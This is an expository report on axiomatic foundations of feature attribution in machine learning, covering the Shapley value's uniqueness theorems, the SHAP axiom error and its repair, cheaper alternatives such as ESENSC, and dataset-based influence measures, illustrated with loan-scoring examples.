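# Axioms for feature attribution: the Shapley value and dataset-based influence measures

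## What is a feature attribution, and why give it axioms?

A feature attribution is a rule that gives each input of a predictive model a number for how much that input contributed to the model's output. Take a bank that scores loan applications by computer. The *model* is a function f: it takes a list of values, say an applicant's age, income and existing debt, and returns a score, which the bank compares with a cut-off. Each entry in the list is a *feature*. The bank's records form a *dataset*, a table with one row per past applicant, and each row carries a *label*, in this case "approved" or "rejected". (In other datasets the label is something that happened later, such as whether the borrower repaid.)

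Suppose an applicant scores 0.35, below the cut-off of 0.50, and wants to know why she failed. She is the *explained point*, the input whose output needs explaining. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call it the explicand. Explaining her score requires a comparison, so many methods use a *baseline*, a reference input whose feature values stand for the absence of a feature. If the baseline is the bank's average applicant, and that applicant scores 0.60, the attribution divides her shortfall of 0.25 among the features. One possible attribution is −0.20 for debt, −0.10 for income and +0.05 for age, which add up to −0.25. The negative values mean that debt and income lowered her score, and the positive value means that her age raised it slightly.

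The choice of baseline matters more than it seems to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a July survey of the field, lists the all-zeros input, the population average and a draw from the training data among the common choices. For a loan, the all-zeros baseline is an applicant aged zero with no income and no debts, and there seems to be little reason to compare a real applicant with that.

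### One applicant or all of them, with the model or without it

The applicant asks about one decision, but a regulator might ask how much age matters across all the bank's decisions. The answers can differ greatly. If age changes the result for only a handful of applicants out of thousands, its importance over the whole dataset is tiny, yet for those few people it is the entire explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi treat importance across the training data as a separate problem from attribution and mostly leave it aside. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) study it in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*. They collected data on which of Google's display adverts appeared for which user profiles, and computed one number per feature for its influence over the whole collection. The highest influence they found was for an advert in Spanish, which is reassuring because one would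 expect that advert to depend on the user's language.

What an investigator can compute also depends on their access to the model. Someone who can query it can make up an applicant who is identical to the real one except for having an average debt, and see what score the model gives. Outsiders often have only the dataset and its labels. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) addresses this second case. Its measures explain a single point using only that point, the dataset and its labels, without querying the model.

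Sliwinski and colleagues avoid querying the classifier for two reasons. The classifier may be secret or unknown, and even an investigator with full access may end up querying it about people who cannot exist. For example, freely swapping feature values between medical records of men and women will eventually produce a record of a pregnant man. Without queries, however, there is no direct information about how the classifier treats anyone outside the dataset, and Sliwinski and colleagues accept that this limits the scope of their method. In this report, an *influence measure* is an attribution rule that works only from a labelled dataset, whether it concerns one point or all of them.

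### Why nobody can simply check the answers

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but nobody ever observes a true value against which to check the −0.20 attributed to debt. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the correct feature importances are unavailable in most real applications. Researchers can create artificial exceptions. For example, Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers plant a known shortcut word in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then see whether an attribution method ranks the word near the top. Failing this test is evidence against a method, but the test doesn't establish how a method should divide credit among several features of an ordinary prediction, where nobody has planted anything.

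Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who all used these methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. By a conflict, they meant that the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in raw values, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable across methods. One interviewee recalled a loan denial in which "bankruptcy" counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another. The interviewee would have trusted the model given the first explanation and distrusted it given the second.

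In a further study, the same team showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The samples are small and the answers self-reported, so the percentages deserve little weight. But even one prediction for which two methods give the same feature opposite signs raises the question of which method to believe, or whether the two measure the same thing.

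Even if nobody can check whether an attribution is correct, it may be possible to check whether the method that produced it satisfies certain axioms. Sarpong and Commey argue that a statement such as "this method's attributions always add up to the difference in output" is a theorem about the method, so it holds on every dataset, whereas benchmark results can change from one dataset to another. They also think that "which explanation is correct?" is usually a badly posed question that comes down to which axioms one prefers. This is some progress, because people can debate principles instead of heatmaps, though disagreements about principles can be just as hard to settle.

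### Axioms, and the theorems built on them

An *axiom* here is a condition that an attribution rule must meet in every case. Many of these conditions are not self-evident, despite the name, so whoever proposes one has to give non-mathematical reasons for it.

A small example shows how axioms can determine attributions. A bank gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a steady job (x₁ = 1) and a clean repayment record (x₂ = 1), and 0 to everyone else, so f = x₁ · x₂. We want to attribute the score of an applicant who has both, relative to a baseline applicant who has neither. The *efficiency* axiom requires the attributions to add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is 1 − 0 = 1. The *symmetry* axiom requires equal attributions for features that play interchangeable roles, as these two do. The only attribution that satisfies both axioms gives each feature one half.

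If the same applicant is instead compared with somebody who has a steady job and a bad record, the job is the same for both and can't explain any of the difference. It therefore gets 0, and by efficiency the record gets the whole 1. Sarpong and Commey use this function to illustrate that both answers are right, each for its own comparison. The axioms determine how to divide the difference once a baseline is chosen, but not which baseline to choose.

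A *characterisation theorem* extends this kind of reasoning from one example to all of them by proving that only one formula, or one family of formulas, satisfies a given list of axioms. The proof shows first that the formula satisfies the axioms, which is usually the easy part, and then that any rule satisfying them must be that formula. The model for such theorems is Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem, which singled out the rule now known as the Shapley value, the basis of the popular attribution method SHAP.

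Anyone who accepts the axioms of such a theorem has to accept the formula, but the theorem gives no reason to accept it to someone who doubts the axioms. A reader who finds the formula's answer absurd in some case therefore has a reason to give up an axiom. The formula is also unique only relative to a particular list of axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that for any two of the three axioms in its statement of Shapley's theorem, some other rule satisfies those two and breaks the third.

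A different list of axioms can single out a different attribution rule. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives five axioms that only its own rule satisfies when there are four or more features. The Shapley value also satisfies two of the five, efficiency and the requirement that a feature that never adds anything gets zero. Another of the axioms limits how much information the rule may use. With 20 features, exact Shapley values need an output for each of the 1,048,576 subsets, while the simple average on which the *ESENSC* rule is built needs only 42. The limit is reasonable in practice, since the full calculation quickly becomes impossible as features are added. But an axiom about how much computation a rule needs is different from an axiom about what a contribution is, and a reader who sees only "uniquely characterised" in an abstract will not know which kind the result depends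 on.

Some sets of axioms determine a family of measures rather than a single one. Sliwinski and colleagues derive a class of influence measures in which the user must still choose how quickly a data point's weight changes with its distance from the point being explained. They say they do not believe in a "universally correct" set of axioms.

The opposite outcome is an *impossibility theorem*, a proof that no rule satisfies every axiom on a list. Datta and colleagues found a similar result when they applied three requirements from Shapley's setting to datasets: symmetry, additivity, and zero attribution for irrelevant features. Additivity means that the attributions for a sum of two valuations are the sums of the attributions for each. With a version of symmetry suited to datasets, the only rule that satisfies all three requirements gives every feature zero. They replaced additivity with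 another axiom and got a usable measure.

Results of this type keep appearing. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input could change to alter the decision. It proves that seven sets of axioms are incompatible, and that for every combination of axioms this doesn't rule out, some explainer satisfies it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that some of them nearly duplicate a combination of others. An impossibility theorem is less interesting if one of its axioms was implausible from the start, because the remedy is then to drop that axiom.

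### From cost shares to features to data

The axioms are older than their use in machine learning. Economists and game theorists wanted to divide the cost of a shared service fairly among the people who use it. In Sundararajan and Najmi's translation to machine learning, the cost function becomes the model, the players become the features, and the cost shares become the attributions. Statisticians were the first to apply the idea to models. Kumar and colleagues trace this to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, who proposed using the Shapley value to divide a linear regression's R², the share of variance it explains, among the predictors. This measured importance over a whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the idea to single predictions, as did Datta, Sen and Zick in 2016 with a method called Quantitative Input Influence. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee brought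 several such methods into one framework called SHAP. Integrated gradients, published the same year by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, derives from the Aumann–Shapley rule, a cost-sharing method for continuous quantities. Datta and colleagues, and later Sliwinski and colleagues, applied the axiomatic approach to labelled data with no model to query.

Along this route the object of the axioms changed. Shapley's axioms concern a *game*, which is a list of values v(S), one for every set S of players. Later axioms concern the function f that a model computes, or a dataset with its labels. The English wording often survives the move intact while the meaning shifts, and the requirement that "an irrelevant feature gets zero", known as the *dummy axiom*, is a good case:

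- In a game, a player gets zero if joining a set of other players never changes the value of that set.
- For a model's function, a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have.
- In a dataset, a feature gets zero if no two rows that differ in that feature alone have different values or labels.

Suppose the bank's model ignores postcode, but postcode is correlated with income. Postcode is then a dummy in the function. It may not be a dummy in the game, however, if v(S) is defined as the average score of the applicants who share the explained applicant's values on the features in S. Knowing her postcode changes that average because it carries information about her income. Sundararajan and Najmi object to attributions from such games because the axioms still hold for the game but no longer have a natural interpretation for the model.

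The dataset version can also go wrong in the other direction, by giving zero to a feature that matters. If age weighs heavily in the bank's decisions, but no two applicants in the table have the same income and debt and different ages, then no pair of rows can reveal the effect. The condition holds by default, and age gets zero. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may lack the necessary pairs. A dataset is itself a game only when every feature has two possible values and every combination appears in the table, so that there is one row for each set of players. With 30 yes-or-no features, that takes more than a billion rows.

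Two kinds of axiom compete in machine learning. A *model-only axiom* is about the function a model computes, without reference to data or labels. A *data-dependent axiom* is about a dataset, its labels or its distribution. Some data-dependent axioms have no model-only counterpart. For example, Sliwinski and colleagues require every feature's influence to be zero on average when coin flips decide the labels, and a function alone has no labels to randomise.

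Sarpong and Commey's catalogue of seventeen axioms gives an idea of where researchers have put their effort. It has five groups.

| Group | Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | A game | Interchangeable players get equal shares |
| Additive surrogate | A simple sum fitted to the model's output at one input | A feature equal to its baseline value gets zero |
| Path | A differentiable function, followed from the baseline to the explained point | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
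| Conservation | The quantity that a rule distributes through a neural network | Each layer passes on the total it receives |
| Robustness | The attribution as the input varies | A small change of input makes only a small change of attribution |

Some of the seventeen axioms in the survey express the same idea under different names. Efficiency appears under that name in the Shapley group, as "local accuracy" among the surrogate axioms, as "completeness" among the path axioms and as "summation-to-delta" under conservation. More importantly, none of the seventeen refers to labels, because the survey covers explanations of predictive models. Sarpong and Commey do discuss an experiment in which researchers retrain a model on shuffled labels and check whether its attributions change, but they record the results in a separate table of empirical evidence because the outcome depends on the implementation,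 the architecture and the dataset.

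## Which axioms single out the Shapley value?

### From a model to a game

Shapley's theorem is about games, so to apply it to a model, we must first turn the model into a game. The players are the n features, which form the set N, and the game assigns a value v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. One simple choice of v(S) is the change in the model's score when a baseline applicant's values on the features in S are replaced with those of the applicant being explained. Other choices can lead to different attributions, but the theorem holds for any v.

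The *marginal contribution* of feature i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins S. It usually depends on S. A steady job may add nothing to the score of an applicant with a bad repayment record and a lot to the score of one with a clean record. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 marginal contributions, and an attribution φᵢ(v) has to compress them into one number. Four axioms, all mentioned earlier, restrict how it may do so. Stated exactly for games, they are:

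- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- **Dummy:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- **Additivity:** φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w with the same players.

The axioms' names and number vary between sources. Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge (2014), in *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions*, call a player who never adds anything a "null player" and use "dummy" for one who always adds the same amount, whoever else is there. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms, which it credits to Shapley's 1953 paper, and one of them implies both efficiency and dummy. This axiom requires the attributions within any set T that includes every player who affects the game to add up to v(T). If player i never matters,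 both N and N without i are such sets, and they have the same value, so i's attribution must be zero.

### The formula

Suppose that the features switch from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, in random order. Credit each feature with the change in value at the moment it switches, and average over all n! orders:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], where P is the set of features ahead of i in the order.

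This is the *random-order form* of the Shapley value. Many orders put the same set S ahead of i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the features that come after i, so collecting equal terms gives the *subset form*:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

For an example, take a bank that gives one point for a sufficient income (x₁) and another point for having both a steady job (x₂) and a clean repayment record (x₃), so that f = x₁ + x₂·x₃. The applicant has all three and the baseline applicant has none. The score therefore rises from 0 to 2, and the credit in each order is as follows:

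| Order | Income | Job | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, job, record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Income, record, job | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Job, income, record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Job, record, income | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Record, income, job | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Record, job, income | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The formula satisfies the axioms. In each row, every change starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the credits add up to v(N), and so do the averaged credits. A feature that never changes the value gets a column of zeros, so its average is zero. Swapping two interchangeable features in every order only rearranges the rows, so the two features get the same average. The formula is additive because it only adds, subtracts and averages values of v.

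### Why no other rule satisfies all four

Uniqueness is the harder half of the theorem. Sarpong and Commey sketch the standard argument, which uses *unanimity games*. For a non-empty set T, the unanimity game u_T assigns 1 to any set that contains all of T and 0 to every other set.

**Step 1: The game is a weighted sum of unanimity games.** Each single player has the coefficient c_{i} = v({i}). Each pair's coefficient is what the pair is worth beyond its two members, c_{i,j} = v({i,j}) − c_{i} − c_{j}. For any larger set T, c_T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside T. The coefficients of all the subsets of S therefore add up to v(S), so v is the sum of the games c_T·u_T. In the loan example, income has the coefficient 1, the pair of job and record has the coefficient 1, and all the others are 0.

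The second step is to divide the value of each game c_T·u_T among the players. A player outside T never changes a coalition's value, so that player gets 0 by the dummy axiom. The players in T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. These amounts add up to c_T by efficiency, so each player in T gets c_T/|T|, whether c_T is positive or negative.

**Step 3.** By additivity, φᵢ(v) is the sum of c_T/|T| over all sets T that contain i. In the loan example, income gets 1/1 and the other two features get 1/2 each, as before.

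Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must produce the numbers in step 3. The random-order formula satisfies the axioms, so it produces the same numbers. The last step also shows that the Shapley value splits every joint effect equally among the features that take part in it, which I think most users would find the plainest description of it.

### Taking one axiom away

If any one of the four axioms is dropped, rules other than the Shapley value satisfy the remaining three. Giving every feature v(N)/n satisfies all the axioms except dummy. Crediting each feature with its marginal contribution in one fixed order, say income first, then job, then record, satisfies all except symmetry.

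Without efficiency, the remaining axioms also allow the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight for every set S. Suppose a bank gives 1 point to applicants who have all three features and 0 to everyone else. The Shapley value is 1/3 for each feature. To compute the Banzhaf value of a steady job, we average over the four sets it can join, which are the empty set, income alone, record alone, and both. The job adds 1 to the last set and 0 to the others, so it gets 1/4, as do the other two features. The total is 3/4, although the score rose by 1. With ten features, each would get 1/512 and the total would be about 0.02.

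In the earlier example, f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, the Banzhaf value is (1, 1/2, 1/2), the same as the Shapley value. They agree because the Banzhaf value gives each member of T the amount c_T/2^(|T|−1), which equals the Shapley share c_T/|T| when T has one or two members and is smaller when T has three or more. The two values can therefore differ only for models in which at least three features interact.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values so that they add up to v(N) restores efficiency but breaks additivity, because the scaling factor changes from game to game. For f = x₁ + x₁·x₂·x₃, the rescaled rule gives x₁ a value of 10/7, whereas rescaling the two terms separately and adding the results gives 4/3.

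*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger family that includes both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. These *probabilistic values* relax efficiency and symmetry and allow any weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions to sets S of other features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the weights depend only on the size of S, the rule is a *semivalue*. The Shapley value gives every size of set the same total weight, whereas the Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, so medium-sized sets dominate because they are the most numerous. With 20 features, a feature's contribution to the full set of the other 19 has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value and 1/524,288 in the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is also a special case of some influence measures for datasets.

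### Young's alternative to additivity

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms, and the Shapley value can be singled out without it. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), the forerunner of Young's better-known 1985 article, replaces both additivity and dummy with *strong monotonicity*. This axiom applies to any two games v and w with the same players. If player i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in v as in w, then φᵢ(v) must be at least as large as φᵢ(w). Young proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity.

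The proof starts with a player i who has the same marginal contributions in two games. Monotonicity applies in both directions, so i's attributions in the two games must be equal. Hence φᵢ depends only on i's own marginal contributions. In the game where every set is worth 0, every player gets 0 by symmetry and efficiency. A player who never adds anything in some other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one and therefore also gets 0, which is the dummy axiom.

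The rest is an induction on the number of unanimity games in the sum. Step 2 above settles the attributions for a single unanimity game. Suppose the attributions must equal the Shapley value for every game with up to k terms, and take a game with k + 1 terms. If a player is missing from some term, deleting that term leaves the player's marginal contributions unchanged, so the player's attribution is the same as in the smaller game, where it is the Shapley value. Players who belong to every term are interchangeable, so they divide equally what efficiency leaves for them, as they do under the Shapley value.

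Young's own 1982 proof is longer because he considers only games in which two separate groups never lose value by joining, and deleting a term can produce a game outside that class. Models often violate this condition. For example, two warning signs together may lower a score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The unrestricted version above is therefore the useful one for explanations.

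Young points out that dummy and linearity together imply the condition his proof needs, which is that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games v and w gets the same attribution in both. Such a player adds nothing in v − w, so dummy gives it 0 there, and by linearity its attributions in v and w must be equal. Deriving dummy and linearity from the condition also requires symmetry and efficiency. Young calls his condition much weaker than the two axioms together and only slightly stronger than dummy alone.

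Strong monotonicity is also easier to defend for models. If the bank retrains its model so that income now adds at least as much as before in every combination with other features, it would be odd for income's attribution to fall. Sarpong and Commey note that this can happen with a common importance score for decision trees, which measures a feature by the "gain" from the splits that use it. But the axiom doesn't apply when income's contribution rises in most combinations and falls in just one, which is probably the usual outcome of retraining. The Banzhaf value is also strongly monotone, so efficiency is still needed to rule it out.

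### Are these the right axioms for an explanation?

**Additivity** requires that if the bank adds the scores of two models, each feature's attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for the two models. This seems reasonable, and it is convenient for ensembles of decision trees, whose output is a sum over trees. TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for such ensembles, takes time proportional to the number of trees.

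But banks often use a score in ways that aren't addition, such as applying a cut-off. Suppose that the bank with f = x₁ + x₂·x₃ approves applicants who score at least 2. Only an applicant with all three features can reach 2, so the decision is the all-or-nothing game, and each feature gets 1/3. Income counts twice as much as a steady job for the score, but they count equally for the approval. Additivity doesn't connect the two attributions because a cut-off is not a sum. The attribution (1, 1/2, 1/2) is correct for the score, but an applicant would be wrong to conclude from it that her income did most to get her the loan.

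The uniqueness proof also needs additivity to hold for more than the models that people actually combine into ensembles. It splits the bank's model into unanimity games, which nobody built or uses, and requires the attributions for those games to add up to the attributions for the model. Young's version avoids this difficulty.

**Efficiency.** The attributions must add up to the total being explained. When several towns share the cost of a water supply, their shares have to add up to the bill because somebody has to pay it. An explanation has no such bill, and the case for efficiency is instead that it puts the attributions on the same scale as the output and leaves no unexplained remainder. An applicant who learns that her three features account for 3/4 of a point will reasonably ask about the other quarter.

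When features interact, requiring the attributions to add up to a fixed total can make them harder to interpret. In the all-or-nothing game, taking away any one feature from the applicant lowers her score by 1, which suggests an attribution of 1 each and a total of 3. Giving any one feature to the baseline applicant doesn't change the score, which suggests 0 each. Each of these numbers measures the effect of a specific change. The Shapley value of 1/3 measures neither effect, and is 1/3 only because the total must be 1. The Banzhaf value of 1/4 does have a direct meaning here, as the probability that adding a feature raises the score when fair coin flips decide which of the others are present.

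Rahwan and colleagues raise a related question about schoolchildren: if a pupil does better or worse in a group than alone, how much of the difference is due to the pupil and how much to the group? An explanation could leave such an effect undivided. For the all-or-nothing score, it could report a single joint effect of 1 for the three features together. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of the Shapley value, the Shapley–Taylor index, that assigns credit to sets of features as well as to single ones. The effect has to be divided when an explanation must satisfy efficiency and give just one number per feature.

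**Symmetry** can be disputed because it takes account only of what is in v. If a steady job came first and made the clean record possible, one might want to give the job more of their joint point. But the function x₂·x₃ doesn't include that history, so symmetry requires an equal split. Some probabilistic values allow unequal weights, but anyone who uses them has to justify the weights.

The **dummy** axiom gives no credit to a feature that never makes a difference. Hardly anyone would object to this, but the choice of v is disputed, as the postcode example showed.

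### The SHAP version and its repair

Most people who use Shapley values to explain models know a different list of axioms, the three properties stated in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP. *Local accuracy* is another name for efficiency. *Missingness* requires an attribution of 0 for any feature absent from the input being explained. *Consistency* is Young's strong monotonicity, restated for two models. Lundberg and Lee claimed that the Shapley value is the only attribution with these three properties. They left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it.

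Local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not by themselves single out the Shapley value. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis from the University of Amsterdam. The counterexample removes features from the input in a fixed order and credits each with the drop in output when it is removed. The drops add up to the whole difference, so local accuracy holds. Absent features get 0 by definition, so missingness holds. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall if all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, and consistency holds. But suppose two features are worth 3 together, 1 each alone, and 0 when both are absent. The feature removed first gets 2 and the other gets 1, even though they are interchangeable. The Shapley value gives each 1.5.

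According to van Batenburg, the original proof goes wrong at a step that swaps two features and assumes that their attributions swap too, which is exactly what symmetry would have to provide. Any fixed order of the features works as a counterexample, and so does any weighted average of orders, so the three properties permit a whole family of attributions.

Simply restoring symmetry makes it incompatible with missingness and local accuracy when some features are absent. Suppose that the input contains feature 1 but not feature 2, and that v is 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both. Missingness requires an attribution of 0 for feature 2. Symmetry requires the same attribution for feature 1, because the two features are interchangeable in v. But local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to 1.

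Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry to features present in the input, and restricts the condition in consistency to sets of such features. He also corrects the published formula, whose weights count absent features in n. In an example with three features, one of them absent, the published weights give attributions that sum to 1 when the output has risen by 2. With these changes, he proves that the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. The proof turns the model into a game among the features present and then applies Young's theorem.

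If every feature is present, the restrictions make no difference and the repair amounts to adding symmetry. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged but changes the argument for using them, because someone who accepts only Lundberg and Lee's three properties can choose another attribution. Sarpong and Commey, writing nine months after the thesis, still make the error of stating the uniqueness result with three properties and no symmetry.

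### Axioms for a cheaper rule

Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, present the fast rule mentioned earlier, which they call ESENSC_rev2. For each feature, the rule averages the marginal contribution from joining the empty set, v({i}) − v(∅), and the marginal contribution from joining all the other features, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). These averages may not add up to the right total, so the rule divides the remainder equally among the features for which at least one of the two contributions is not zero. The other features get 0.

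An earlier version divided the remainder among all features, including those that never change the output. Hiraki and colleagues remark that one might accept this among people as generosity towards a partner who contributed nothing, but it makes no sense in an explanation.

The rule should come close to the Shapley value. Feature i's contribution to the empty set is its own coefficient c_{i}, and its contribution to the set of all other features is the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains i. The average of the two therefore includes half of each joint effect involving i. Half is exactly the Shapley share for a pair of features, so if a model has only pairwise interactions, the averages already add up to the total and the two rules agree. Differences arise only with interactions of three or more features, where half is more than the Shapley share and the remainder has to compensate.

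Hiraki and colleagues tested the agreement on the California Housing dataset, which has eight features, using a neural network and XGBoost, a popular method for building tree ensembles. They added columns of random noise to reach up to 16 features, the largest number for which they computed exact Shapley values. They measured disagreement as the average absolute difference from the exact values, divided by the standard deviation of the model's predictions. By this measure, the new rule did about as well as Permutation SHAP, a standard approximation that averages over sampled orders, and clearly better than Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted regression to sampled subsets. With 16 features, the new rule needs 34 values of v, while Permutation SHAP was allowed 330 model evaluations.

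The results come from one dataset and appear in graphs without exact figures. The noise columns also make the test easier, because useless features have attributions near zero under any sensible rule, which lowers the average difference. Hiraki and colleagues suggest this may explain why the disagreement shrinks as features are added. A harder test would use models with strong interactions among many features.

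The theorem behind the rule has a similar weakness. Its first three axioms are efficiency, dummy and the limit on information, which rules out sets with between 2 and n − 2 members. The fourth requires that if the difference between the marginal contributions of i and j is the same in two games, the difference between their attributions must be the same too. Unrestricted, this axiom together with efficiency and dummy characterises the Shapley value, a result that Hiraki and colleagues take from Casajus. They restrict the axiom to games in which the same features pass the non-zero test. The fifth axiom requires that if the averages of the two contributions already add up to the total, those averages must be the attributions. This comes close to writing the formula into the axioms, and a reader who sees no special merit in the average has little reason to accept the axiom.

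A method can satisfy all five axioms and still give all the credit to a feature that barely matters. Suppose a bank gives 1 point to applicants who have a steady job and a clean record, or a guarantor and collateral, or both pairs. It adds 0.01 for a phone number on file. The applicant has all five features and the baseline applicant has none. None of the four main features adds anything alone, and the applicant can lose any one of them without losing the point, so they all fail the non-zero test and get 0. The phone number passes the test and gets the entire 1.01. The Shapley value gives the phone number 0.01 and the other four features 1/4 each.

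Hiraki and colleagues replace absent features with values from the data instead of a single baseline. This softens the effect because exact zeros become rare. If every feature is present in half of the bank's applicants, independently of the others, the four main features each get 0.131 under the faster rule and 0.141 under the Shapley value. But the phone number gets 0.0425 under the faster rule, compared with 0.005 under the Shapley value, because it receives an equal share of a remainder to which it contributed nothing.

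## Does the uniqueness survive when players become features?

In the phone-number example, a steady job had a Shapley value of 1/4 when a single baseline applicant supplied the missing values, and 0.141 when they came from the data. The model, the applicant and the axioms were the same, but the game was different. Shapley's theorem starts from a game v, and a model alone doesn't define one. The model f returns a score only if every feature has a value, so someone has to decide what v(S) should be when the features outside S are missing.

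According to Sundararajan and Najmi, an early method by Štrumbelj and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for every subset of the features. With 20 features, that takes over a million models, and the attributions describe all the models together instead of the one that made the decision. Most later methods keep the original model and fill in the missing values.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

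Write x for the explained point, x_S for its values on the features in S, and X for a random row of the data. There are three common choices of v(S):

- **Baseline Shapley:** v(S) = f(x_S; x′ on the other features), where x′ is the baseline. The missing values come from one reference input.
- **Marginal Shapley:** v(S) = E[f(x_S; X on the other features)]. To compute it, take each row of the dataset, overwrite the features in S with the applicant's values, run the model, and average the scores.
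- **Conditional Shapley:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. To compute it, keep only the rows that agree with the applicant on every feature in S, and average their scores.

With the second and third choices, v(∅) is the average score, so the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average. Subtracting the average from every v(S) makes v(∅) zero, as the theorem requires, and changes no marginal contribution. Marginal Shapley is also the average of the baseline Shapley values computed with each row of the data in turn as the baseline.

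Datta, Sen and Zick presented Quantitative Input Influence (QII) in their 2016 paper *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. The method needs query access to the system and some knowledge of the data, but no access to the code. It is close to marginal Shapley, but it draws each missing feature separately from its own column, whereas marginal Shapley takes all the missing values from the same row. Sundararajan and Najmi give a small example in which the two methods disagree. Let f = x₁·x₂, and suppose that half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average of f is 1/2 over the real rows but 1/4 if the two columns are drawn separately, because half of the resulting pairs are (0, 1) or (1, 0). For the point (1, 1), marginal Shapley gives each feature 1/4 and QII gives each 3/8.

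Marginal Shapley, conditional Shapley and QII give the same values when the features are statistically independent, though real features rarely are. Under independence, knowing the applicant's values on S gives no information about the other features.

### A copied coin flip

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features. A fair coin flip sets x₁ to 0 or 1, and x₂ always has the same value. The model is f = x₁, so it does not use x₂. We want to explain why its output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 1/2.

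| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row for x₂. In the marginal game, setting x₂ = 1 does not change the distribution of x₁, so the expected output remains 1/2. In the conditional game, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1.

In the marginal game, x₁ contributes 1/2 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ always contributes 0, so the attributions are (1/2, 0). In the conditional game, whichever feature joins first contributes 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4), even though the model does not use x₂.

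Like the postcode in the loan example, x₂ is a dummy in the function but not in the conditional game, where adding it to the empty set raises the value from 1/2 to 1. Each column of the table defines a game, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms for it. The uniqueness theorem therefore still holds, but it does not determine which column to use. Unlike conditional Shapley, marginal Shapley also satisfies the version of the dummy axiom for models.

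Sundararajan and Najmi describe how this could mislead an auditor. Suppose that a fairness rule forbids a model to use a certain feature, and the model complies. Conditional Shapley may still give the feature a large attribution, and the auditor may conclude that the model broke the rule. (An auditor who is looking for proxies might want to see that attribution, but that is a different question from what the model uses.)

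*The Many Shapley Values* raises a similar objection about symmetry, which also applies to marginal Shapley. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Feature x₁ is 2 in 90% of rows and x₂ is 2 in only 10%. At the point (2, 2), x₁ gets 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.9, although f treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct because the attributions explain why the output differs from the average, and an unusual value explains more of that difference than a common one. Their reply seems right, since even the symmetry axiom for baseline Shapley requires the two features to have equal baseline values, and here the averages that serve as baselines are unequal.

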